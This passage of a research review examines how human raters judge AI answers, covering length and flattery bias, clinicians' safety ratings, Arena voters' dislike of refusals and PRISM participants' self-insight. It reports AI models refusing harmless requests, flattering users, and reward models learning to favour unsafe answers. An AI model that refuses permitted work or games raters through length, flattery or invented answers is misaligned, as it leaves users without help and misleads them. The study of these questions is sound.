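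Prolific also sorts votes into "taste wins", where the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering, and "cheap wins", where the less effective answer won and was longer or more flattering. Taste wins were 2.49 times as common. This ratio also depends on how often each combination of features appears in the pairs, so it doesn't measure how much weight raters give effectiveness relative to length and flattery. The ratio has probably fallen, because the gap between the two kinds of win narrowed from about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 to about 6 in 2026, while the share of votes decided on surface features rose from 6.6% towards 9%. If that share is the cheap wins, taste wins are now less than twice as common, and most votes are neither.

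Prolific sells access to ordinary people, so it has a commercial interest in finding that they judge well. Its *Beyond Technical Evals* describes HUMAINE as designed for AI labs and model creators, among others. Some of the results are less convenient for the company, such as the finding that people still reward flattery. The paper also reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, got top marks from the LLM judge for helpfulness and completeness but finished in the bottom half of people's preferences.

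### Lawyers comparing documents

*JudgmentBench*, published in May 2026, tests experts on long and difficult texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers to 30 legal tasks, such as summarising a contract's terms for a client. For each task, it was told to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision, completeness and judgment. The intended order of quality was therefore known in advance, but it rests on those instructions, not on a check of each document.

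Fifty-one practising lawyers judged the results. On some tasks they scored each document against a rubric, a list of specific points that earn or lose marks. On others they compared the documents in pairs and chose the better one.

| Measure | Pairwise choice | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
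| Rank correlation after pooling the lawyers' judgments | 0.91 | 0.15 |

Pooling helps so much because it cancels mistakes that differ between people. About 17 lawyers judged each kind of pair on each task. If each lawyer is right two-thirds of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right more than 90% of the time. The rubrics gained little from pooling because the better and worse versions got the same score on about three-quarters of criterion-level comparisons.

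Pairwise choice looks like the better method on these results, but a preference for length could produce the same pattern, because the better document in the original pairs was nearly always the longer one. Pooling the lawyers' judgments doesn't remove a preference they share.

The researchers therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more comparisons with the length difference reversed. They kept each excellent document and had the model write a new, longer version of the weaker one. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the target for the new version was 1,300. The table shows how often the lawyers chose the excellent document.

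| Pair | Original lengths | Reversed lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All 300 comparisons | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The excellent documents went from winning most comparisons to losing most of them. To separate the two influences, the researchers assumed that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it. If Q is the advantage from quality and L the advantage from length, then

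0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

These give Q = 0.070 and L = 0.133. About two-thirds of the excellent documents' original advantage was associated with length, and at equal lengths they would have won about 57% of the time. That estimate is uncertain because there were so few lawyers (95% confidence interval about 51% to 63%). But 57% is only slightly above the rubrics' 54%, so much of the advantage of pairwise choice may have come from length. Nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengthened documents, though that would have been the fairer comparison.

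The lawyers may have been right to change their minds. A model that has to write 1,300 words instead of 700 will probably cover more of the law, and the only evidence that the new version was still worse is the instruction to be intermediate. In the original pairs, the lawyers matched the intended order about as often when the documents differed by fewer than 337 words (64.0%) as when they differed by more than 961 (65.7%). If they preferred length for its own sake, a larger gap should have had a larger effect, unless they noticed only which document was longer.

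### Why the results differ

How much correctness counts probably depends most on how visible the error is. False statements are harder to notice than bad grammar, and Hosking and colleagues found that an assertive tone makes them even harder to notice. HUMAINE's raters do better partly because users can often see whether the model achieved their goal by answering their question, even if they don't know whether the answer is true.

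*The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, an experiment registered by Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), would directly measure how knowing the correct answer affects ratings. Under the plan, 800 US adults answer multiple-choice questions, see an AI's answer to each and rate it. The software randomly decides whether the AI is right and whether it agrees with the participant. The AI's explanations come from prewritten templates, so wording does not vary systematically with correctness. Half the participants learn the correct answer before they rate the AI, and half learn it afterwards. If only participants who already know the correct answer give wrong answers low ratings, the problem is that raters fail to detect errors. If participants who know the correct answer still give wrong answers high ratings when the AI agrees with them, they are knowingly rewarding agreement. The registration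 has no results yet.

Expertise makes errors more visible, which fits the difference between Wu and Aji's experts and crowdworkers. But expertise helps only if the expert reads closely enough to use it, and most of the lawyers left themselves little time for that. The reported gaps and ratios in length suggest that the three versions of a typical document totaled roughly 4,500 words. At the median pace, a lawyer made the three comparisons in about six minutes, or around 780 words a minute. That is about three times an ordinary reading speed, so most of the lawyers must have skimmed. The researchers suggest that pairwise choice may have been faster partly because the lawyers relied on shortcuts such as length. They had encouraged the lawyers to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation, which left time for a closer reading.

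Access to sources has a similar limit, because a rater who can look up a claim still has to suspect it first. No study here gave sources to only some raters, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### When two answers are nearly tied

The remaining difference between the studies is how close the two answers are in substance. Surface cues decide more votes when the answers are close, even if raters give those cues the same weight. Suppose an answer's better formatting is worth 0.25 on the Bradley-Terry scale. Against a rival that is equal in substance, it raises the answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. Against a rival that is better by 2 in substance, it raises the chance from 12% to only 15%, so the better answer still wins 85% of the time.

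The same reasoning gives the share of votes that surface cues reverse. Assume that differences in visible substance and differences in surface appeal are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations S and F, and that raters choose the answer with the higher total. Surface appeal then overturns the choice that substance alone would have produced in a share of pairs equal to

arctan(F / S) / π

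| Typical difference in substance | Votes that surface appeal reverses |
|---|---|
| Four times the difference in surface appeal | 8% |
| Twice the difference | 15% |
| Equal to the difference | 25% |

Raters in all three rows have the same preferences, and only the answers differ. As models become more alike in quality, surface cues should therefore determine a growing share of votes. Prolific explains the rise from 6.6% towards 9% this way.

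The way HUMAINE pairs models could also have contributed. According to Petrova and colleagues, an algorithm picks the match-ups whose outcome is hardest to predict, so the data contain more close contests than random pairing would produce. As the algorithm learns which models are similar, it may pair them more often, and the share of votes decided on surface features could rise even if the models stayed the same.

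In at least 22% of comparisons, participants aged 18 to 34 chose an overall winner despite rating the two models equal on task performance and reasoning. They called a tie on task performance and reasoning in 32% of comparisons, but an overall tie in only 9.7%. Among people over 55, the share who chose a winner despite such a tie was at least 26% of comparisons. Ties on communication style were much rarer, at 17 to 20% in every age group, so participants could often have chosen a winner based on style.

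A close vote may still depend on something that matters. Prolific predicted people's choices from features of the conversations with only about 66% accuracy, mostly because close contests were hard to predict. Prolific suggests that these contests often depended on whether an answer fitted the person's own situation or committed to a recommendation, which the features didn't capture well. Someone choosing between two correct answers also loses little by taking the one that is easier to read.

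Relying on surface cues does harm when the answers seem equally correct but aren't. A rater who never calculates the areas of the two cake pans sees no difference in substance between the answers, however wrong one of them is.

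## What do raters respond to when they judge safety?

Clinicians who compare medical answers usually choose the one they also rate as safer. Arena voters strongly disfavour refusals, even when the request looks harmful. These results come from two different tasks, rating how safe an answer is and choosing a preferred answer when safety is at stake. None of the studies checked whether an answer later harmed anyone, so "safe" here means that someone judged the answer safe.

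### Rating safety and choosing an answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get past the lock screen on a phone. One answer refuses, and the other gives working instructions. A rater asked which answer is safer will probably pick the refusal, because it wouldn't help a thief. The same rater may well prefer the instructions, because many people who ask have forgotten their own code. Both judgments are reasonable, but a developer who collects only the preference can't infer the safety rating from it.

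Clinical safety is a different problem because a wrong drug dose endangers whoever follows it, and an expert can check the dose like any other fact. The phone instructions may be accurate and still do harm, depending on whose phone it is, which a rater can't tell from the answer. Users who vote on their own conversations also have little reason to consider that harm, because they benefit from the instructions and it falls on the phone's owner, who has no vote.

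### Clinicians' choices and their own safety ratings

*Preferred, Not Safer* uses data from MOOVE, a platform on which clinicians evaluate AI answers to clinical questions. More than 700 clinicians in over 28 countries made 26,804 choices between answers from 13 models, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on qualities such as harmlessness and accuracy. A negative score means the answer could mislead or endanger a patient.

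In 5,168 comparisons, the clinician who chose between the two answers also scored both. The table shows how the chosen answer's scores compared with the rejected answer's.

| Quality | Higher | The same | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

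The researchers conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, emphasising that the chosen answer was no better than the rejected one in 39 to 46% of comparisons, depending on the quality, and no better on any quality in 19.8%. But nearly all of these cases are ties. When a clinician gave the two answers different scores for harmlessness, the safer one was chosen 93% of the time (54.0 / 58.0), and the figure for accuracy is 97%. A tie is not evidence of a bad choice, because someone who considers two answers equally safe has to choose on other grounds. Some ties may hide small differences, though, since the scale has only five points.

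The researchers also tested how well different groups of features predicted the choices. They used McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 when the features predict no better than chance and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect.

| Features | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Refusal and escalation, such as advising urgent care | 0.0002 |
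| All of them | 0.731 |

They call length, clarity and completeness the "surface signal" and conclude that it explains slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than safety does. The surface signal also explains more than safety within surgery, paediatrics and internal medicine, and the gap is widest in urology.

However, the two main groups of features overlap heavily. Adding all the other features to accuracy and harmlessness raises the figure by 0.180, and adding accuracy and harmlessness to the rest raises it by about 0.143. Either group could account for the remaining 0.41 or so of the 0.731 total. The gap of 0.037 between the groups therefore means little.

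The label "surface" is also questionable. An answer about chest pain that leaves out the warning signs of a heart attack is unsafe because it is incomplete, and a muddled explanation of a dose can be dangerous too. Of the three features, only length is a surface cue in the usual sense, and the researchers didn't report how well length alone predicts the choices.

A halo effect may have affected all these figures, because the person who chose an answer also scored it. A clinician who liked an answer overall may have scored it higher on clarity, completeness, accuracy and harmlessness. This would make every group of features look more predictive and contradictions look rarer than they are, so the 4% figure for harmlessness could be too low. Other clinicians could test for this by scoring the answers without knowing which one had won, although clinicians agreed less about accuracy than about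 most other qualities.

Longer answers may even have been more likely to be harmful in this collection. Clinicians gave failing scores for harmlessness to 49.7% of the longer answers and 22.6% of the shorter ones, although the winning answers tended to be longer. Both figures are higher than any single model's failure rate in the paper (at most 18.0%), so the two analyses must have counted differently. Harder cases probably led to both longer answers and more errors, so a fair test would compare long and short answers to the same case.

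The comparison between models is weaker evidence. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed in 7.2%. One of the paper's figures gives a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the scores and failure rates listed for 12 models give about −0.06, practically no relation. A model's failure rate also depends partly on which questions it received, because the models answered different sets. Some models had to interpret heart traces, where 89.9% of answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness.

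### Refusals and disclaimers as cues

A refusal is easy to notice, and a rater can take it as a sign that the model is careful or that it is useless. It is more than a surface cue, because replacing it with instructions changes what the user can do. A disclaimer is often only a surface cue. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that says it doesn't encourage gambling and then supplies the betting formula. Deleting the disclaimer would leave the formula just as risky. But a disclaimer that persuades a reader to see a doctor does make an answer safer.

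Refusals explained almost none of the clinicians' choices, but they were rare, at about 5% of answers or fewer. A rare feature can't explain many choices, even if raters base their choice on it every time it appears. To measure its effect, researchers have to look separately at the comparisons in which it appears.

Pasch analysed 49,938 Arena votes on single-question conversations. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. The classifier matched his labels on 88% of the hand-labelled answers held back for testing. "Ethical" refusals and disclaimers cite harm, law or morality, while "technical" ones cite a limitation, such as no access to current prices. The table shows how often each kind of answer won. The remaining votes were losses or ties.

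| Type of answer | All votes | Against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Pasch found that an ethical disclaimer lowered an answer's chance of winning by 7 percentage points, a technical refusal by 21 and an ethical refusal by 37, after controlling for the models and the length of both answers. Answers with ethical disclaimers seem to do as well as normal answers only because they were sometimes compared with refusals.

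Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse than technical ones because users feel judged. Ethical refusals may also do worse because they compete against better answers. If someone asks for today's gold price and neither model can look it up, the model that answers anyway will probably get it wrong, so a refusal has a fair chance of winning. If someone asks for a crude joke, the other model can usually write one, so a refusal is more likely to lose.

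### Are voters rejecting caution or overcaution?

A lost vote doesn't show whether a refusal was justified. Pasch ran the refused requests through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as hate or instructions for crime, and it flagged only 30% of them. The others included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games, where a voter could reasonably object to a refusal.

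Voters were somewhat more forgiving of ethical refusals when the tool had flagged the request, but they still rarely preferred them. Ethical refusals won 11% of votes and lost 43% for flagged requests, compared with 7% and 55% for unflagged ones. The breakdown by type of content is less reliable, because the paper reports identical results for sexual and violent requests despite very different numbers of votes.

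An extra standard deviation of length also raised an ethical refusal's chance of winning by 9 percentage points, but length made no clear difference to technical refusals. A longer refusal may give a reason or suggest an alternative, so raters may have been responding to useful content.

People who send risky requests to Arena may differ from its other users, so any dislike of refusals they show is weak evidence of what other users would choose. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) therefore model the decision to write a risky prompt together with the vote.

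Other research suggests that refusals put some users off. A model may refuse a request once and answer a nearly identical one another time. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used chat logs from 15 models to compare how often users sent another message in each case. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise enough estimates, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Continuing isn't always a sign of satisfaction, though, as the estimated effect for GPT-3.5 Turbo was positive in one dataset, which Kireyev attributes to users who repeated the refused request.

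In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with invented answers than with a statement that the AI couldn't answer. When such refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, which is still low. The AI refused because it was unable to answer, not because answering would be dangerous. But a rater who prefers an invented answer to an admission of ignorance is rewarding a habit that is unsafe in any field where errors matter.

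Raters may still mark down refusals when asked directly about ethics. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of about 480 people, how the chatbot responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. Participants reacted most negatively to flat refusals and least negatively to partial compliance, which gives general information without actionable detail. They may have thought intent was irrelevant, or their irritation at a refusal may have lowered their ethical rating too, as in a halo effect.

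Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that LLM judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users did, but found no such difference for technical refusals. Replacing people with an LLM judge would therefore change the ratings of ethical refusals without establishing which refusals were right.

### The same refusal in different datasets

Arena's voters don't represent all raters. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for the features that predict choices in seven preference datasets, without deciding on those features beforehand. They represented each answer as an embedding, a list of numbers that captures aspects of its meaning, and took the difference between the embeddings of the two answers being compared. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then broke each difference down into a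 few recurring features, which a language model described in words. They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held fixed. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 points |
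| Anthropic | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points |
| Anthropic | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 points |

Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests but marked down evasive answers in general. PRISM's participants also marked down answers in which a model wouldn't give an opinion. A rater who cares about both safety and usefulness should judge roughly this way. A single average weight on refusal would hide this pattern, because the value of a refusal depends on the request.

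The difference from Arena may come from the raters, the requests or the task. Anthropic paid workers to help train a harmless assistant, while Arena asks visitors which answer best fits their own needs. A developer who combines the two datasets trains on contradictory preferences.

Movva and colleagues then took the Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and relabelled the refusal as the winner. In these pairs, the refusing answer had typically turned down a toxic request, while the other had often produced unsafe content. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the right answer in only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models on which guessing would score 25%. Relabelling 1,000 votes raised the score to 46.2%, with no clear loss on the rest of the test.

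The reward model had evidently learned to favour unsafe answers from a small share of the votes. But the new model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Its scores for maths and following instructions don't show whether it had also begun to favour refusals of harmless requests. The changes also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 112 Elo points in the chatbot rankings, putting it above Gemini 1.5 Pro, and moved 16 of the 30 models by at least 50 points.

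Relabelling also replaces the voters' standard with the researchers'. *Preferred, Not Safer* describes a milder correction based on the clinicians' own ratings. It reverses a vote only when the clinician who cast it scored the rejected answer higher for harmlessness or accuracy. Arena's voters gave no separate safety ratings, so nobody can tell whether they thought the unsafe answers were safe or knew the risk and wanted them anyway.

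### Dialect and the rater's background

Ratings of harm can depend on cues unrelated to harm. The best-known example, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), predates modern chatbots. It found that in widely used collections of tweets, raters were more likely to label a tweet toxic if it contained features of African American English. Classifiers trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to call tweets by African Americans offensive as tweets by others. When told a tweet's likely dialect, raters labelled significantly fewer of the African American English tweets as offensive.

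Dialect is usually a surface cue, because a writer can change a remark's dialect without changing how hostile it is. But some words mean different things depending on the speaker, so a rater who doesn't know the dialect may mistake a greeting for an insult. Telling raters about the dialect helps them interpret the words. The study used people's tweets, so it doesn't measure how much dialect affects ratings of AI answers.

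Raters' backgrounds matter too, but most datasets have too few ratings of each item to show how. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *DICES Dataset* by having 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 ratings of each conversation, compared with the typical three to five.

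Suppose 40% of people would call a conversation unsafe. The majority of three randomly chosen raters will then call it unsafe about 35% of the time and safe about 65% of the time. Either label doesn't show that people disagree, and another small panel could easily produce the opposite one. With 104 raters, the share who call the conversation unsafe will usually be within about 10 percentage points of the true 40%.

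The groups in DICES also differed in how much their members agreed with one another, but which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed most according to a standard measure of reliability that adjusts for chance agreement. White raters agreed most, and multiracial raters least, when the researchers measured how concentrated the answers were on a single option. A demographic category is only a rough substitute for the experiences that shape a person's judgment.

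### What a forced choice hides

A single rater may find more than one label reasonable. A sarcastic remark might be toxic or harmless depending on who reads it, but most rating forms accept only one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this forced choice with a form that lets raters select every label they consider reasonable.

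In the invented example below, two groups of raters judge the same remark. Raters who find both labels reasonable are equally likely to pick either when they have to choose one.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 30% | 10% |
| Both labels are reasonable | 0% | 40% |
| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 70% | 50% |
| Choose "toxic" when forced | 30% | 30% |
| Accept "toxic" as reasonable | 30% | 50% |

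The two groups make the same forced choices, although 50% of group B and only 30% of group A would accept the label "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues proved that, even without careless errors, nobody can recover raters' full views from forced choices unless the form has an option for every combination of labels. In this example, a "maybe" option would be enough if raters always used it when both labels seemed reasonable.

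The lost information can greatly change estimates of harm. Guerdan and colleagues reanalysed Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, but could not separate ratings of "not toxic" from ratings of "hard to say". They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters would accept that label. When they assumed that just 5% of the people who chose either of those options would also have accepted "toxic", the estimated share of toxic comments doubled. Because the 5% was assumed, the result shows how sensitive the estimate is but does not establish the true share.

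Preference ratings are similarly ambiguous. A rater who marks a refusal and a set of instructions as tied may think that both are acceptable, that neither is, or that the better one depends on who is asking.

### When people dispute the criterion

More time or expertise can resolve some disagreements about safety, such as those over a drug dose, but others remain because people have different values or expect different consequences. For example, people may disagree about whether a chatbot should explain how to unlock a phone because they differ in how they weigh helping a locked-out owner against the risk of helping a thief.

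The choice of criterion can determine the result of a lens analysis of safety ratings. Suppose whether a rater judges an answer unsafe depends on two uncorrelated cues, detailed dangerous instructions and crude language. The table compares the weight the rater gives each cue with that cue's validity under two standards of safety.

| | Dangerous detail | Crude language | Matching index, G |
|---|---|---|---|
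| Rater's weights | 0.30 | 0.60 | – |
| Standard A: physical harm | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Standard B: physical harm and offence | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The rater relies far too much on crude language if the standard covers only physical harm, but the same weights are almost ideal if it also covers offence. A low G might therefore reflect poor judgment or a different idea of what safety means.

Even when experts do the rating, someone has to choose what counts as unsafe. A trust and safety specialist labelled all 350 DICES conversations, but the questions covered political statements and the promotion of brands as well as physical harm. A rater who sees nothing dangerous in a chatbot recommending a brand of shoes may disagree with the company's policy rather than have overlooked a danger.

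The majority view of other raters can be an even worse criterion. If most of them treat African American English as a sign of toxicity, a rater with the same bias will get a high G, and one who ignores dialect will seem to be overlooking useful evidence. Similarly, the clinicians' scores in *Preferred, Not Safer* show whether clinicians' choices fit their own views of safety, but not whether those views are correct.

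Researchers have to state whose standard they are using when they say whether raters give too much weight to refusals, disclaimers or dialect. They can repeat the analysis under other standards to see how much the answer changes. It should change little for a wrong drug dose, because nearly everyone agrees on what counts as harm. In the locked phone example, raters could be giving a refusal too much weight under one standard and too little under another.

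## Do raters know which cues sway them?

Raters can usually say which qualities they want in an answer, such as accuracy or helpfulness, but those stated preferences are little guide to which visible features raise their ratings. If raters knew how much each cue affected their ratings, developers could ask them. For more than fifty years, psychologists have compared the weights people say they give to cues with the weights estimated from their judgments, and a large analysis of the PRISM dataset has now made a similar comparison for AI answers. That analysis measures what raters reward, with no independent check of whether the answers were correct.

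### Stated weights and captured weights

In 1971, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed studies in which clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from test scores, or stockbrokers judged shares from figures such as the earnings ratio. Researchers compared how much the participants said they had relied on each item with weights inferred from their actual judgments, a method called policy capturing. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, quote the review's conclusion that every study that allowed this comparison found "serious discrepancies", but they also note that almost all the studies found some agreement.

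Nisbett and Wilson attributed that agreement to training. Stockbrokers learn which figures are supposed to matter, so they could probably give roughly the right weights before looking at any shares. To test whether brokers also have self-knowledge, Nisbett and Wilson suggested asking them both which weights they use and which weights an average colleague uses. If a broker's answer about the colleague predicts the broker's own judgments as well as the self-report does, the self-report shows no special self-knowledge.

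They argue more broadly that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it. In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked directly. Unlike the knit or the weave, a pair's place on the table doesn't seem a sensible reason for choosing it.

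A rater may correctly say that an answer won because it was thorough, but this doesn't prove that the rater observed the cause, because an outsider might have guessed the same. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, participants read a job applicant's file and judged her on four qualities. The researchers had varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilt coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants' estimates of how these details had affected their judgments of her intelligence correlated 0.94 with the true effects, but the correlations for sympathy, flexibility and liking were only 0.14, 0.11 and −0.31. Outsiders who had never seen the file, and only guessed how such details would affect someone's judgments, were about as accurate as the participants on all four qualities (0.98 for intelligence).

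People can even reverse cause and effect. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a lecturer who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version found his accent and appearance more irritating, though these were essentially the same in both versions. They then said his accent and appearance had made them like him less. A halo effect could lead raters of AI answers to make the same mistake. A rater could give an answer a higher accuracy score because they liked it, then cite its accuracy as the reason they liked it.

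Later research suggests that people know more about how they choose. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine attributes, then report how much weight they had given each one. The correlation between the reported weights and those estimated from their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Some participants had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices, which suggests that they had some direct knowledge of how they chose.

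The older studies may have underestimated self-knowledge because of how they measured it. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants combined all the attributes in a weighted sum, while the others used shortcuts that a standard regression describes poorly. The review *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014) also attributes exaggerated claims about unconscious influences to inadequate tests of awareness. In their analysis of PRISM, Chen and colleagues cite *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992) among the evidence that self-insight is real but partial and depends on how researchers measure it.

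In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that included their colleagues' policies. They recognised the policies they had stated themselves no better than those the researchers had inferred from their decisions. A doctor who fails to recognise an inferred policy may therefore be struggling with how it is presented, and may still know what influenced the decisions.

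Raters of AI answers have a harder task than the people choosing homes. Morris and colleagues labelled every attribute and varied it deliberately, whereas a rater has to notice an answer's features without labels. The high correlations for homes are probably closer to the best raters could achieve than to what they usually achieve.

### What PRISM's participants rewarded

PRISM's 1,396 participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how much various qualities mattered to them in an AI's answers. They then had a median of six conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. After each conversation, participants rated their top-scoring answer on seven of the qualities and said how much each quality had mattered in choosing it. They also commented in their own words.

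Chen and colleagues measured twelve features in the text of 29,347 answers. Seven were meant to represent the seven qualities, and the other five were features that the survey had not asked about. They then fitted this regression:

rating = conversation effect + Σ (weight × feature) + model effect + position effect + error

The conversation effect limits the comparison to answers to the same prompt. The model and position effects account for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen. Each weight in the table is the change in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a feature, with the other features held fixed.

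| Text feature | Quality it was meant to represent | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | – | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | – | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | – | +1.93 |
| No broken-off or repetitive text | Fluency | +1.58 |
| Similarity to the participant's self-description | Shared values | +0.83 |
| Phrases such as "on the other hand" | Diversity of views | +0.65 |
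| Numbers and capitalised words | Factuality | −0.51 |
| Positive sentiment | – | +0.19 |
| Phrases such as "great question" | – | +0.09 |
| Varied vocabulary | Creativity | −0.07 |
| Caution phrases, such as "be careful" | Safety | +0.05 |

Length, which the survey didn't mention, had the largest weight. Caution phrases had almost none, although participants rated the importance of safety at 80.5 on average. They may still have considered safety, because an answer can be safe without such phrases.

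The model and position effects accounted for 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%. The remaining 74.4% may come from content that the features don't measure, differences between participants or erratic scoring.

The weights also depended on the type of conversation. Length counted for 1.68 points more when participants discussed a controversial topic than when they chose their own subject, and the penalty for refusal language was 1.18 points smaller. A participant who reported one weight for length would be averaging weights that differed between conversation types.

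Participants' ratings of their favourite answers suggest how length might sway them. They rated longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, and answers with more lists and headings as more helpful and creative. These associations were weak. Length had a standardised association of 0.09 with perceived factuality when the researchers measured it relative to the rival answers, and 0.16 when they used the answer's own length. The number of figures and capitalised words, which was meant to represent factuality, had almost no association with perceived factuality. Nobody checked the facts, so the longer answers may really have been more factual, or participants may have mistaken detail for accuracy.

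### Why stated priorities matched some measures and not others

If people know what they reward, someone who cares more than most about factuality should also favor factual answers more than most. Nearly everyone called factuality important (88.7 on average), so Chen and colleagues tested this prediction using relative priorities, which show how a participant rated one quality compared with the other six.

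Each quality had three measures. The simplest was the matching text feature from the table. The second combined all twelve features, weighted to predict how participants perceived the quality. The third was other participants' average perception of the model that wrote the answer, regardless of the answer's text. The table shows how much the weight on a quality rose, on average, when a participant's relative priority for it was one standard deviation higher.

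| Measure of the quality | Increase in weight |
|---|---|
| Matching text feature | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Combination of all twelve features | 0.42 |
| Other people's perceptions of the model | 0.93 |

A participant might care about factuality above all and reward every answer that seems factual. The matching text feature counts numbers and capitalised words, which can appear in false answers and be missing from true ones. This count was almost unrelated to how factual answers seemed, so the participant wouldn't reward it, and the test would show no link between priority and ratings even if the participant had perfect self-knowledge.

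Other people's perceptions are a better measure because people partly agree about which models seem factual. If most participants found a model's answers factual, any given participant probably did too and scored them higher. Averaging over many people also removes much of the error in individual perceptions. The combination of twelve features had neither advantage and predicted new perceptions poorly, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.12, which may be why its result fell in between.

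The last result could have reflected general quality, because models that seemed factual also tended to seem helpful, fluent and so on. Chen and colleagues checked this by pairing each priority with a different quality, for example testing whether people who valued factuality favoured models that others found creative. The average effect for these mismatched pairs was −0.06. So people who valued a quality did favour models that others perceived as strong on it, although the effect for matched pairs was less than one point on a 100-point scale.

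Even so, the raters may not have recognised which answers were factual. If most people take long answers to be factual, someone who values factuality will favour models that write long answers, and those models will seem to be factual because other people also perceive them that way.

### Requests for shorter or longer answers

Participants' comments revealed more about how much weight they gave length. Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to find comments asking for shorter or longer answers. The rules detected at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and at least one for longer answers from 24%. For each conversation, the researchers calculated the share of the participant's other conversations with requests for shorter answers, minus the share with requests for longer ones.

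Participants with a higher net share gave length less weight. Someone who had asked for shorter answers in one of five other conversations would give length an estimated 1.2 points less weight (6.16 × 0.2) than someone who had made no requests. The link remained when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations, so participants weren't just describing ratings they had already given. When the researchers included both the requests and the seven relative priorities in one regression, the requests still predicted the weight on length, but the priorities didn't detectably improve the prediction.

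People who ask for a shorter answer are referring directly to length, the feature the researchers measured. If someone gives helpfulness a high priority, we still can't tell whether they find long answers helpful. People also made the requests in response to real answers, whereas they stated their priorities in a survey before the conversations began.

Puzzlingly, a request for a shorter answer had no detectable link with the weight raters gave to length in the same conversation. Perhaps people complain about length most often when the best available answer was long. They would give it a high score and then ask for something shorter, which would hide the link in that conversation but not in others.

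Compared with an independent coder, the rules also found only about a fifth of the requests, and roughly a quarter of the comments they flagged weren't requests of that kind. More complete coding could change the size of the estimate.

### Lack of insight or poor measurement?

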